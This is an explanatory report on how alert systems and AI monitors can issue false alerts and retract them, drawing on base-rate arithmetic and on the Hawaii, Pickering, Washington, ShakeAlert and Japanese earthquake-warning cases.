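# How AI systems should retract and correct their own high-stakes alerts

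## What an alert is and how it can be wrong

An alert is a message that tells people or machines to act at once because of a danger. Governments send alerts about earthquakes, tsunamis and missiles, and hospitals and computer security teams send them to their own staff. Some alerts now come from AI monitors, which use a learned model to watch data. Any of these senders can issue a wrong alert, and must then tell everyone that it was wrong. Mishra (2026) reported in *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert* that people in the United Arab Emirates received a missile alert on 26 June 2026, an all-clear within minutes, and then a message asking them to disregard the alert.

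### The stages of an alert

Most alerts pass through roughly the same stages. A sensor takes readings, a detector interprets them, and a threshold determines whether the result counts as a danger. A person or program then decides to send a message, which travels over some channel to a recipient. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, is a good example because its stages are well documented. Applying these stages to AI monitors is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because an AI monitor also takes in data, scores it and sends a message to someone.

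ShakeAlert's sensors are mostly seismometers, and telemetry lines carry their readings to data centers. Bad input can enter here when an instrument breaks or picks up city noise, and a broken line can spoil the readings of several instruments at once. USGS (2026) found that a communications fault caused false readings at three of the five stations behind a false alert in December 2025.

The detector uses the readings to estimate where an earthquake began and how large it is. According to the Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech*, the software then feeds that estimate into a model of ground motion, which predicts how strongly each place will shake. The alert is based on this prediction, so a wrong estimate can easily lead to a wrong alert area. If the detector places an earthquake 100 km from its true origin, the warning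 goes to the wrong towns.

The alert threshold is the estimated probability or score above which a system raises an alert. ShakeAlert's threshold for public alerts is an estimated magnitude of 4.5. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* that the designers set it below the level where damage is likely because the system sometimes underestimates magnitude. The designers accepted some alerts for harmless shaking so that the system would miss fewer harmful earthquakes.

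Crossing the threshold does not always send an alert by itself. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test* reported that ShakeAlert needs several seismometers to detect movement before it sends an alert, and that the whole process is automatic. In other systems, a person decides whether to send the alert. Passing an alert to someone with more power to act, such as a reviewer, the police or the public, is called escalation. Errors can also occur at this step. In 2018, for example, a state employee in Hawaii sent a live alert during a drill.

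An alert's message can be wrong even when the detection is right. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (OASIS, 2010), a general format for public warnings, has separate fields for the area, the headline, the instruction, the expiry time and a status code that distinguishes an actual alert from an exercise or a test. A mistake in any of these fields can do harm. For example, telling people to evacuate when they should shelter can send them into danger.

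Delivery problems can make an alert arrive late or more than once. Rowan (2022), in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, found that warnings sent through the federal government's channels often arrived more than five seconds late or not at all, while phone apps usually delivered them in under five seconds. A phone that receives both may show the same alert twice, and people can mistake the second copy for a warning of another earthquake. A stale copy is worse, because people may respond to a danger that has passed. The expiry field is meant to prevent this, but it is optional. If the sender leaves it out, OASIS lets each recipient decide when the message expires.

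The channels also reach different people. According to BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, all Californians get a phone alert for earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or higher if the expected shaking is strong enough, but only users of the MyShake app get one for earthquakes between 4.5 and 5.0. Anyone correcting an alert has to know which channels carried it.

### Machines that act on alerts

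Some recipients are machines. When a ShakeAlert warning comes in, a BART server signals trains to slow down without needing a driver's approval. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2017) describes how, with a few seconds' notice, elevators can stop at the nearest floor and open their doors, and plants can halt critical processes.

Metrolink, a passenger railway in Southern California, introduced its first warning system in September 2021. It sent automated messages instructing train crews to slow or stop. The next system, which Insurance Journal (2022) described while the railway was still testing it, linked the warnings to the train control system so that trains would brake automatically. Automatic braking removes the moment a crew member would have had to doubt an odd message before acting on it.

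Machines are connected to alerts because they respond this quickly, but their speed also limits what a correction can do. A correction that arrives a minute later may stop a person who is still getting ready to leave. The train will already have responded, so the correction can only begin to reverse that response. This is quick if the train has only slowed down, but restarting an industrial process may take much longer.

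Machines can also pass alerts on. One scenario that guided the design of the Common Alerting Protocol describes a beach where each tsunami siren combines its own readings with those of its neighbors and sounds without a human order. The same network sends a summary to regional and national alerting systems, so a mistake on one beach could reach those systems too.

### False alerts, missed events and corrections

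A false alert is an alert for a danger that does not exist, or does not exist where the alert arrived. A missed event is a real danger for which the people at risk got no alert. A single mistake can cause both, as when an alert goes to the wrong town and the town in danger gets none.

Counting such errors requires a rule for matching alerts to events. ShakeAlert's operators call an alert false if the official earthquake catalog contains no event within 100 km and 30 seconds of it. By that rule, Lux and colleagues counted seven false events among the 95 that reached the public threshold between October 2019 and September 2023. Six were real earthquakes that the system had located badly, mostly at the edges of the sensor network, and only one did not correspond to any earthquake. This distinction may not matter much to someone told to take cover far from the shaking.

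A correction is any later message that fixes an alert by changing or withdrawing it. A retraction is a correction that withdraws an alert because it was wrong. An all-clear tells people that a danger has passed, which implies that there was one. The Emirati authorities sent both a retraction and an all-clear. Someone who saw only the all-clear could reasonably conclude that a missile had been on its way. A false all-clear tells people they are safe while the danger is still real, and a mistaken retraction does the same harm.

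Message formats only partly preserve this distinction. In the Common Alerting Protocol, the recommended-response code "AllClear" means that the event no longer poses a threat. Version 1.2 defines the message type "Cancel" only as canceling an earlier message. A proposal in OASIS's issue tracker would define it as repudiating a false alarm, but the proposal is marked unresolved. A program that reads only the "Cancel" code therefore cannot determine whether the original alert was wrong.

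### Why most alerts for a rare danger are false

Suppose a detector watches for a disaster in short, equal periods. It catches 99% of real events and gives a false alert in 1 of every 10,000 periods in which nothing happens. Real events occur in 1 of every 1,000,000 periods. This last figure is the base rate, or how often the danger occurs in the cases the system watches.

About 100 real events occur in 100 million periods, and the detector catches 99 of them. The periods without an event produce about 10,000 false alerts, at a false-alert rate of 1 in 10,000. So 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts are true, or about 1 in 100. If a period lasts a minute, the system raises a false alert about once a week, and a real event occurs about once every two years.

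The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are true = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alert rate)

When the base rate is tiny, the second term in the denominator far exceeds the first unless the false alert rate is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for intrusion detection software. He assumed a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If the software caught every intrusive record and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alerts would be true. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Raising the false alert rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false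 alerts limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. He also believed that a security officer who faced mostly false alerts would soon learn to ignore them all, though the paper does not test that.

People often overestimate how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for this figure often give the test's 80% detection rate instead.

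The same detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending only on the base rate. In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector of AI-written essays catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 100 are AI-written, it flags 590, and only 95 of those (16%) are AI-written. If half the essays were AI-written, 95% of its flags would be correct. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect on an AI security task in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. When attacks made up 2% of the cases, a detector that ranked cases fairly well still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

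Common measures of performance can hide all this. In the disaster example, a detector that never fires would be accurate in 999,999 of every million periods. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that is 99% accurate but detects nothing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports a related problem with tools that courts use to predict violence before trial. Major validation studies usually report how well a tool ranks people, but rarely how many of its "high-risk" flags are right.

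A system that sends many false alerts can still be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives alerts a 20% probability, about 20% of them are real. About four in five are false, but acting on these alerts may still be sensible if the danger is grave and the precaution is minor. In the Common Alerting Protocol, the label "Likely" means a probability above about 50%, so a sender who put it on the disaster detector's alerts would be badly miscalibrated. A calibrated system can also become miscalibrated when the base rate changes. A stated probability of 95% that was correct for the evenly mixed essays would be far too high for the pile with 100 AI-written ones.

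### A second signal or a higher threshold

One remedy is to wait for a second signal. Suppose another detector with the same error rates watches the same periods, and the system sends an alert only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both fire wrongly in 1 of every 100 million periods (10,000 × 10,000), and both catch a real event 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). Over 100 million periods, the system sends 98 true alerts and 1 false alert, and misses one more event than a single detector would.

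This result depends almost entirely on the detectors' errors being independent. If 1% of each detector's false firings come from a fault they share, such as a failed communications line, the pair raises about 100 more false alerts and only half its alerts are true. Two AI models that read the same misleading text may share far more than 1% of their errors.

The other remedy is to raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more events. Axelsson notes that detection and false alarm rates are linked. A detector can catch every event by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Real detectors lie in between, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reports a similar result for systems that flag people who match a list of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false flags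 very quickly, but past a certain point it also misses real targets, which offsets some of the gain.

The steepness of the trade-off depends on the detector. The figures below assume that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for empty periods and one for real events, spaced to give the original error rates. They cover 100 million periods with 100 real events.

| Rule for sending an alert | Events caught | Events missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
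|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, original threshold | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One signal, higher threshold | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| One signal, much higher threshold | 67 | 33 | 1 | 98.5% |
| Two independent signals | 98 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
| Two signals, 1% of false firings shared | 98 | 2 | 101 | 49% |

On these numbers, adding a second independent signal is a far better choice than raising the threshold, but a second signal isn't always available and takes time to arrive. Rowan gives about 20 seconds from the start of an earthquake as the time for getting a warning out, so a system that waits too long for confirmation has in effect missed the event. ShakeAlert uses several stations, and 94 of its 95 public-level events corresponded to real earthquakes, compared with 1 in 100 for the single detector. Its task is also easier, because earthquakes of that size are much more common than the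 one-in-a-million disaster.

Even the best row in the table contains a false alert. With one-minute periods, one site would send a false alert about every 190 years, but an operator running the same system at 1,000 sites would see one about every ten weeks. The only sure way to prevent false alerts is to stop sending alerts, which means missing every event. Anyone who builds an alert system for a rare danger should therefore expect it to send some false alerts, and should build the means of retracting them before the first one goes out.

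Each alert needs an identifier that a later message can refer to, and the sender needs a list of the channels and machines that received it. The system also needs a retraction threshold, the estimated probability below which it withdraws an alert. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone should also measure the time to correction, which is the time from the wrong alert to a correction on the channels that carried it. A notice on a website does not count as a correction for people who got the alert on their phones.

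## Why human agencies were slow to correct false alerts

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. Its staff knew within about two minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to say so on the channels that had carried the alert. In January 2020, officials in Ontario took 108 minutes to withdraw a false alert about a nuclear power plant. In November 2026, Washington State sounded its tsunami sirens when no tsunami threatened the coast, and had no procedure for telling residents about the mistake.

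People sent all three alerts, with no AI monitor involved. The cases are still useful because investigators and reporters documented much of what officials did between the alert and the correction. To correct an alert, someone has to notice the error, confirm it, find out who may retract the alert, write a message, and send it on the original channels. These steps often overlapped, and in Ontario officials had to confirm the same fact several times.

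### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The Hawaii alert began as a drill. Staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone carriers, found that Hawaii's emergency management agency regularly ran missile drills without telling its warning officers beforehand, to make the conditions more realistic. The midnight shift completed one drill that morning without trouble, and its supervisor then decided to run another as the shifts changed. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), a statement to a Senate committee by the deputy chief of the FCC's public safety bureau, reports that the day supervisor heard about the second drill only minutes before it began and assumed that the midnight shift would handle it, so nobody supervised it.

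The false alert started with a recorded message that included both the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and the script of a live missile alert, with the line "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer, who later stated in writing that he had believed the attack was real, sent a live alert at 8:07 a.m. Most of the state's broadcasters received it within seconds and relayed it through the Emergency Alert System, and the four national phone carriers sent it as a Wireless Emergency Alert. McGinnis noted that neither system gives broadcasters or carriers discretion to question an alert.

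The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. According to the timeline it gave the press that day, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018), officials received the alert on their own phones at 8:10 and started to cancel it. The two times are slightly inconsistent, but both put the discovery within three minutes of the alert. The agency had canceled the alert by 8:13. The cancellation kept the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range, but it sent nothing to phones that had already displayed it.

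The agency made its first public announcement on social media at 8:20, according to the FCC's final investigation report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The correction reached phones and broadcasts at 8:45, after what McGinnis called widespread panic.

The 38 minutes divide into 2 minutes before the agency told the governor, 11 more before it told its social media followers, and 25 more before it told everyone else. About two thirds of the delay came after the agency had retracted the alert in public. By 8:20 it had found the error and written a message admitting it, but it had no prepared way to send that message over the two alert systems. The agency had finished the drill's checklist eight days earlier, and McGinnis found that the checklist contained no protocol for telling the public that an alert was false.

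The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it. A rule requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert, because the sender was the only person who thought the attack was real. The claim about the delay is harder to prove, because a written plan does not guarantee that anyone will use it, as Ontario's experience later showed. But the 25 minutes after the social media notice are difficult to explain except by the lack of a plan.

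Officials changed their explanation as they investigated. On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) gave human error as the cause. Seventeen days later, a state report attributed both the alert and the slow correction to weak management controls and poorly designed software as well as human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The later explanation is more convincing because one officer's mistake can account for the alert, but not for the 36 minutes the agency took to issue a correction after it knew the alert was false.

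### Recommendations and reporting rules after Hawaii

McGinnis listed the main recommendations before the FCC published them. Agencies should practice in a closed test environment, and their software should separate live alerts from tests more clearly. At least two authorized people should check any alert that will reach a large share of the population. Each agency should also write a procedure for false alerts that requires a correction over the same systems that carried the alert and by any other available means. Other recommendations covered social media, notifying the press, and backup lines of communication.

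The FCC planned to promote these best practices through outreach. Hawaii adopted several quickly. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) listed a suspension of all drills and a two-person rule for both tests and real missile alerts. The agency also began reviewing its cancellation procedures on the day of the alert. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) agreed to require alert software vendors to include preview and cancel functions and provisions for training.

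In July 2018, the FCC adopted a rule requiring broadcasters, cable operators and other companies in the Emergency Alert System to email it within 24 hours of discovering that they have sent the public a false alert. The rule does not apply to the state and local agencies that write such alerts. Since 2021, FCC rules have encouraged, but not required, those agencies and FEMA to report false alerts.

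Reports of false alerts can help a regulator find patterns, but they do little for someone sheltering from a missile. The reporting rule sets a 24-hour limit for informing the FCC but no limit for correcting the alert.

### Pickering nuclear plant, 12 January 2020

Ontario's Provincial Emergency Operations Centre sends alerts through Alert Ready, a national system that can interrupt radio and television and sound a distinct tone on phones. Pelmorex, a private company, runs the part that collects alerts and passes them to broadcasters and carriers. At each shift change, a duty officer logged in and out of the live system, then sent a practice alert on a training system. The two systems used the same password, the same templates and very similar screens, and an officer could have both open at once.

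On 12 January 2020, an officer who thought they had switched to the training system sent the public a saved message about the Pickering nuclear plant. It arrived at 7:23 a.m. This is the best documented of the three corrections because the Government of Ontario investigated and published a timeline drawn from interviews, emails, call logs and text messages.

The officer recognized the mistake immediately and at 7:25 called an off-duty supervisor, who advised following the cancellation procedure and notifying the managers on call. The second duty officer then reached one of those managers, who asked how the cancellation would go out, but the second officer wasn't sure. At 7:39 the centre emailed emergency staff that the "Retraction Process has begun!", but the public received no retraction on their phones for another 92 minutes.

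The centre's policy required officers to end every alert that had interrupted broadcasts, specifically including those issued in error. The officer was supposed to draft an end message and send it in the same format as the original. Nobody referred to this policy in that morning's correspondence or in interviews afterwards. The centre also had no template for an end message, although it kept templates for nuclear emergencies.

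Inconsistent terms made the procedure harder to find. Staff talked about "retracting" the alert, but investigators found no definition or process under that name. The centre's policy used "ending", while the system's user guide covered "canceling" and did not mention alerts sent in error. Staff also asked Pelmorex to "pull it down", a phrase that appeared in neither organization's documents.

Pelmorex added to the delay by repeatedly advising against a second alert. By 7:47, one of its employees had told the centre that the alert had expired and needed no further action, and had suggested not using Alert Ready to tell the public about the error. The company later argued that a second intrusive alert would undermine trust in the system. That concern is reasonable for alerts in general, but it is a weak reason to leave a false nuclear alert uncorrected. When an alert expires, it stops broadcasting,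 but people who have already read it are not told that it was false.

Alert Ready's *Statement in Response to Radiological Hazard Alert in Ontario* (2020) says the government issuer alone decides whether to issue an alert. By that account, Ontario never needed Pelmorex's agreement. Its supervisors still spent much of the morning debating whether to send a second alert and whether it should interrupt broadcasts. One option was a "non-intrusive" alert. At 8:33 a Pelmorex employee explained that televisions, radios and phones would not receive one directly, so it would have missed most of the people who needed it.

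The facts also became less clear as they moved up the hierarchy. At 7:41 a supervisor texted a deputy solicitor general, a senior official in the responsible ministry, that there was no real event at the plant. At 8:03 an email among senior executives mentioned a power outage there. Some equipment on a reactor already shut down for maintenance had briefly lost power during the night, but this was unrelated to the alert. A conference call confirmed at 8:15 that the alert was an error, 52 minutes after the officer who sent it knew this.

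By then others had begun telling the public that the alert was false. The Weather Network, a television channel that Pelmorex owns, had broadcast a notice by 7:54, and the plant's operator posted one on Twitter at 8:06. At 8:24 the provincial Cabinet Office asked whether a second alert was coming, because it was concerned that other means would reach fewer people than the first alert had.

The interval from 7:23 to 9:11 divides roughly as follows:

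| Period | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7:23–7:25 | 2 | The officer noticed the error and called a supervisor |
| 7:25–8:10 | 45 | Staff looked for a procedure and for instructions; nobody had yet sent the supervisors a draft |
| 8:10–8:43 | 33 | Officials discussed and approved the draft, and debated which kind of alert to use |
| 8:43–8:55 | 12 | The solicitor general's office requested an edit, and supervisors settled on an intrusive alert |
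| 8:55–9:11 | 16 | The centre sent the alert while officials were still handling the edit |

One officer could send the original alert alone by re-entering a password. The correction needed approval from the deputy solicitor general and the ministry's communications staff, who had played no part in the original alert. The less dangerous message therefore got the stricter checks, which is understandable because a second mistake would have been embarrassing. Only one manager had credentials for the alert system, and most had no training on it.

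The two duty officers had been in the job for about six weeks and had missed half of their planned job shadowing because of a flood emergency. The officer who sent the alert was working a seventh consecutive day. Trainees had brought up the Hawaii alert during their course in November 2019, but the course gave them no specific instructions for preventing or handling a similar mistake. Investigators found no evidence that the centre, Pelmorex or the system's governing council had changed anything in response to the Hawaii alert.

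Ontario made several changes after its own false alert. The centre now requires an end message immediately after any alert sent in error and has French templates for these messages. Both January alerts had gone out only in English. The emergency translation service aimed to respond within 30 minutes, so translating the correction that morning might have delayed it further. The centre also introduced separate logins for the live and training systems and now requires two officers for the shift-change test. The ministry said it would ask the governing council to require two people for every live alert and to clarify who is responsible for ending one.

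### Washington's tsunami sirens, 29 November 2026

Washington's false tsunami alert followed an earthquake near Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:08 p.m. and a correct warning for another area. At 7:14 the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a bulletin that did not put Washington under a warning, though the center said it was still evaluating the danger to other parts of the Pacific coast. State staff then activated all 121 sirens on the coast. The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026) gives these details but not the exact time the sirens were activated.

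OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) quotes a state spokesperson who said staff "saw the warning and activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning." The state expects at least two people to review a bulletin together before deciding, and a week later it was still examining whether they had. If they had, two people made the same mistake, and requiring a second person's approval would offer less protection than the FCC's account of Hawaii suggests.

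The staff probably had time to read the bulletin more carefully. According to OPB, a recent state analysis estimated that waves from a very large earthquake near Kodiak Island would take more than three hours to reach several towns on Washington's outer coast, and the Aleutians are farther away. The state's procedures put speed first because evacuations take a long time, but a few minutes of reading would have used only a small part of the available warning time.

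Washington's procedures call for sounding the sirens before notifying local agencies, so Clallam County's emergency team learned of the alert by hearing the sirens. The team opened an emergency operations center with the city of Port Angeles and sought official confirmation that the state was not under threat. Pacific County's emergency agency later described how hard it had been to gather information about the event, since there was no threat. Grays Harbor County's dispatch center received more than 900 emergency calls in 90 minutes.

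At 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the bulletin, Clallam County's sheriff posted on the social network Nextdoor that evacuees could safely go home. The county also sent a notice through its emergency notification system. The sheriff's office called its message an all-clear, but it was a retraction, because no tsunami had threatened the county. At 8:36 p.m., KIRO 7's *No current tsunami threat to Washington, NWS says* (2026) carried the state's statement that there was no threat.

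The state said it had "soon determined" that Washington was safe, but did not say when. The Sequim Post describes corrections sent by notification system and social media, but none over the sirens. A spoken correction over the sirens might not have helped everyone. In KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026), a resident of Ocean Shores said he heard the announcement repeat over and over but could not understand it.

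The state has acknowledged that it had detailed procedures for sounding the sirens but none for telling residents that it had sounded them by mistake. It made temporary changes to its procedures after the alert and began an after-action review, which was still under way on 7 December 2026. Until the state publishes that review, nobody outside the agency can say how long the staff took to discover their mistake or what they did next. The FCC's reporting duty covers companies in the Emergency Alert System but not a state's sirens, so it does not require the state to disclose this information.

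### Where the time went

The table gives the minutes from each alert to the later events. For Washington, it counts from the 7:14 bulletin, which came before the sirens, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

| | Hawaii 2018 | Pickering 2020 | Washington 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's staff know the alert is false | 2 | 2 or less | "Soon"; no time given |
| First known public notice | 13 (social media) | 31 or less (television) | 69 or less (Clallam County) |
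| Correction on the original channels | 38 | 108 | None reported |
| Procedure for correcting a false alert | None | Existed, but unused | None |
| People needed to send the alert | 1 | 1 | At least 2 expected |

The false alerts in Hawaii and Ontario are strong evidence that corrections were slow mainly because staff lacked authority and preparation. In each case staff knew about the error within about two minutes, which was 5% of the total delay in Hawaii and 2% in Ontario, so detecting it faster would have saved almost no time.

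Hawaii's main problem was preparation, while Ontario had problems with both preparation and authority. Hawaii's agency was willing to retract the alert publicly at 8:20, so a lack of authority can hardly explain the next 25 minutes. Ontario had a procedure that nobody used and no template, and then it spent 33 minutes getting a short message approved.

Ontario's duty officers knew at 7:23 that the alert was false, but the executives who took over the decision were still sorting out the story about the power outage 40 minutes later. Moving the decision up the hierarchy took control of the correction away from the people with the clearest knowledge. If the officers had kept the authority to retract their own alert, the executives' confusion would have mattered much less.

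Washington fits the claim less well. Its staff seem to have believed their own alert, at least at first, so some of the delay must have been the time they took to notice the error. Local officials then needed time to confirm it, because nobody had told them about the activation. Lack of preparation also played a part, but the available times do not show how large.

The Hawaii and Ontario results also may not fully apply to AI monitors, because both alerts came out of exercises and no sensor reading suggested a danger. Anyone who knew about the exercise could be certain that the alert was false. An AI monitor's false alerts are more likely to come from misreading real data, and the people checking them may need much longer to establish that nothing is wrong. Noticing and confirming the error could therefore take up a far larger share of the delay than it did in Hawaii or Ontario.

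### Delays that software could remove

Software could have saved the most time on writing and sending the correction. A system that stores each alert's area and channels can prepare a matching retraction along with the alert, in every language the agency uses. Staff would then only need to approve it. The "cancel" function would also have to message everyone who received the alert, because Hawaii's cancellation at 8:13 only stopped further delivery.

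With a template for retractions and permission to use it, Ontario's duty officers could have corrected the false alert within about 25 minutes instead of 108, by a rough estimate. They began their shift-change routine at 7:00, and the false alert reached the public at 7:23, so logging in, choosing a template and sending an alert took at most 23 minutes. Even if they had needed the full 23 minutes again after the 7:25 phone call, the correction would have gone out by 7:48. A well-designed system would probably need only a few minutes.

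Software could have helped Washington earlier in the process. Its siren system already lets staff select particular areas. A program could compare their selection with the areas named in the bulletin and block any siren outside them, or at least ask staff for an explanation. If the sirens had already sounded, the same comparison would reveal the error within seconds. A program could also notify every county when a siren is activated, so local officials would not first have to work out what they were hearing.

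Fixing other delays requires people to make decisions. Software can find the manager on call, but it can't determine whether a duty officer should be allowed to retract an alert without a manager's approval. The agency has to settle that in advance, considering that an officer who can withdraw any alert in seconds could also withdraw a real one by mistake. Software also couldn't have resolved the dispute in Ontario over whether a second alert would damage public trust.

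Software also can't supply evidence that does not exist yet. At 7:14 p.m., Washington's staff could have learned from the bulletin that their state was not under a warning, but not that it was safe, because the tsunami center was still evaluating the danger to other coasts. Announcing immediately that there was no threat would have gone beyond the evidence, and with a different earthquake it might have been a false all-clear. The state could still have corrected the sirens' instruction right away by telling people that Washington was not under a tsunami warning and that the center was still assessing the risk. It could then have sent a second message when the center ruled out a threat.

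Even a fast correction would have come too late for some people in Ocean Shores. Drivers there were soon stuck in traffic on the way to higher ground, and some reportedly drove on the wrong side of the road.

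## How automated earthquake warnings failed and were withdrawn

On 4 December 2025, people in Nevada and California got an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened. On 16 October 2026, phones across northern and central Japan sounded an alarm for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and hardly anyone in Japan could have felt it. Software sent both alerts without human approval, and the operators later withdrew them. The withdrawal in Japan took about eight minutes, compared with 38 minutes for a false alert in Hawaii and 108 minutes for one in Ontario.

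Both systems run on rules and formulas that seismologists wrote, and neither operator has blamed a learned model for its false alerts. Applying their lessons to AI monitors is therefore an inference. The inference is strongest for failures caused by bad input data and faulty software updates, which can also affect AI monitors.

### Why nobody approves each warning first

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 7 km per second and usually do little damage, and S waves, which travel at about 4 km per second and bring the strong shaking. A seismometer near the source picks up the P waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and a warning can then reach distant towns before the S waves do.

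Suppose an earthquake starts 100 km from a town and 20 km from the nearest seismometer. The P waves reach the seismometer after about 3 seconds, and the S waves reach the town after 25. That leaves 22 seconds to process the data, deliver the message and take cover. If a duty officer took 30 seconds to approve the alert, it would reach the town after the S waves did. The same delay would leave every town within at least 120 km without a warning, and those towns usually get the worst shaking.

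A magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, in northern Japan, on 8 December 2025. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued a warning 4.1 seconds after detecting the first waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. If the JMA had waited longer, it would have had data from more seismometers and probably a better estimate, but fewer people would have had time to act on the warning.

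JMA sends the public a "warning" when its software predicts shaking of at least "lower 5" on Japan's 0-to-7 intensity scale (Xinhua, *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning*, 2026). A "forecast" has a lower threshold and goes mainly to companies, which use it to stop machines or pass it on through apps. JMA counted 33 warnings and 1,215 forecasts in 2024. Staff could easily approve three or four messages a day if they had more than a few seconds for each.

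### ShakeAlert's five stations

ShakeAlert sent the false alert in Nevada just after 8 a.m., despite a rule that should have made it unlikely. Jeff McGuire, the system's chief scientist, said that it needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, before it sends an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). The rule protects against a passing truck or a broken instrument at a single site, but that morning data from five stations met the requirement.

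Three of the five stations gave false readings because of the communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centers. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the fourth station's false reading to a malfunctioning seismometer and the fifth's to local noise in a city. Urban stations often trigger on noise, but the signal is rarely strong enough to matter.

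Five stations reported an earthquake, but only three separate malfunctions caused their reports. Counting stations is a safeguard only if the stations fail independently. Suppose any one station gives a false reading in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. Four particular stations that fail independently would all give false readings in the same minute about once in a trillion minutes, or roughly once in two million years. Now suppose three of them share a communications line that corrupts all three readings in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. All four readings would then be false whenever the line and the fourth station failed in the same minute, which would happen about once in a million minutes, or roughly every two years. These rates are made up, but real ones would show the same pattern.

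Putting more stations on the same line would barely change the second figure. A better rule would count the separate lines, power supplies and instrument types behind the readings, and treat three stations on one line as one source. The software could also check the stations that reported nothing. A real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have shaken other seismometers in the area, so the lack of shaking there made a real earthquake less likely.

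USGS wrote that ShakeAlert's existing safeguards against such signals had "proved insufficient", but it did not describe them. Five members of Congress had already asked the agency's director how ShakeAlert validates anomalous readings before it alerts the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They wrote six days after the alert, which had reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. In January, USGS promised to change how the software recognizes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

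The explanation changed between December and January. On the day of the alert, the ShakeAlert team thought a software error might have caused it, and McGuire said scientists were examining whether the software had failed to filter out a false trigger. He also mentioned anomalies in the data from Nevada. In January, USGS put much more weight on the communications line, the broken instrument and the noise, though it still called this finding preliminary. The two accounts are compatible, since good software should have rejected the bad readings, but they suggest different repairs. An engineer who had only the first account might improve the filter and leave three stations on one unreliable line.

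USGS withdrew the alert before it knew the cause. Staff are on watch around the clock, and McGuire said they checked the data when the alert went out, decided the alert was false and removed it from the agency's web pages. He called this standard operating procedure, which Hawaii's agency lacked in 2018.

It is less clear how well the correction reached people. The alert had gone out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. FOX 5 DC reported that USGS deleted the event from its website "moments later" and posted on X that there had been no earthquake. The report did not mention any correction sent to phones. One person wrote that MyShake had woken her up and that the earthquake was gone from the list when she looked again. Deleting the entry corrected the list but left her to work out whether there had been an earthquake.

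### Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning

The earthquake near Kamchatka struck at about 12:38 p.m., roughly 160 km underground. At 12:40, JMA's software placed it in the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan, with a magnitude of 9.9. It sent a public warning to areas from Hokkaido in the north to central Japan. It forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of the scale, in Hokkaido and Tohoku, according to Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). The strongest shaking that instruments recorded in Japan was 1, in Hakodate. CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reported that millions of phones sounded the alarm.

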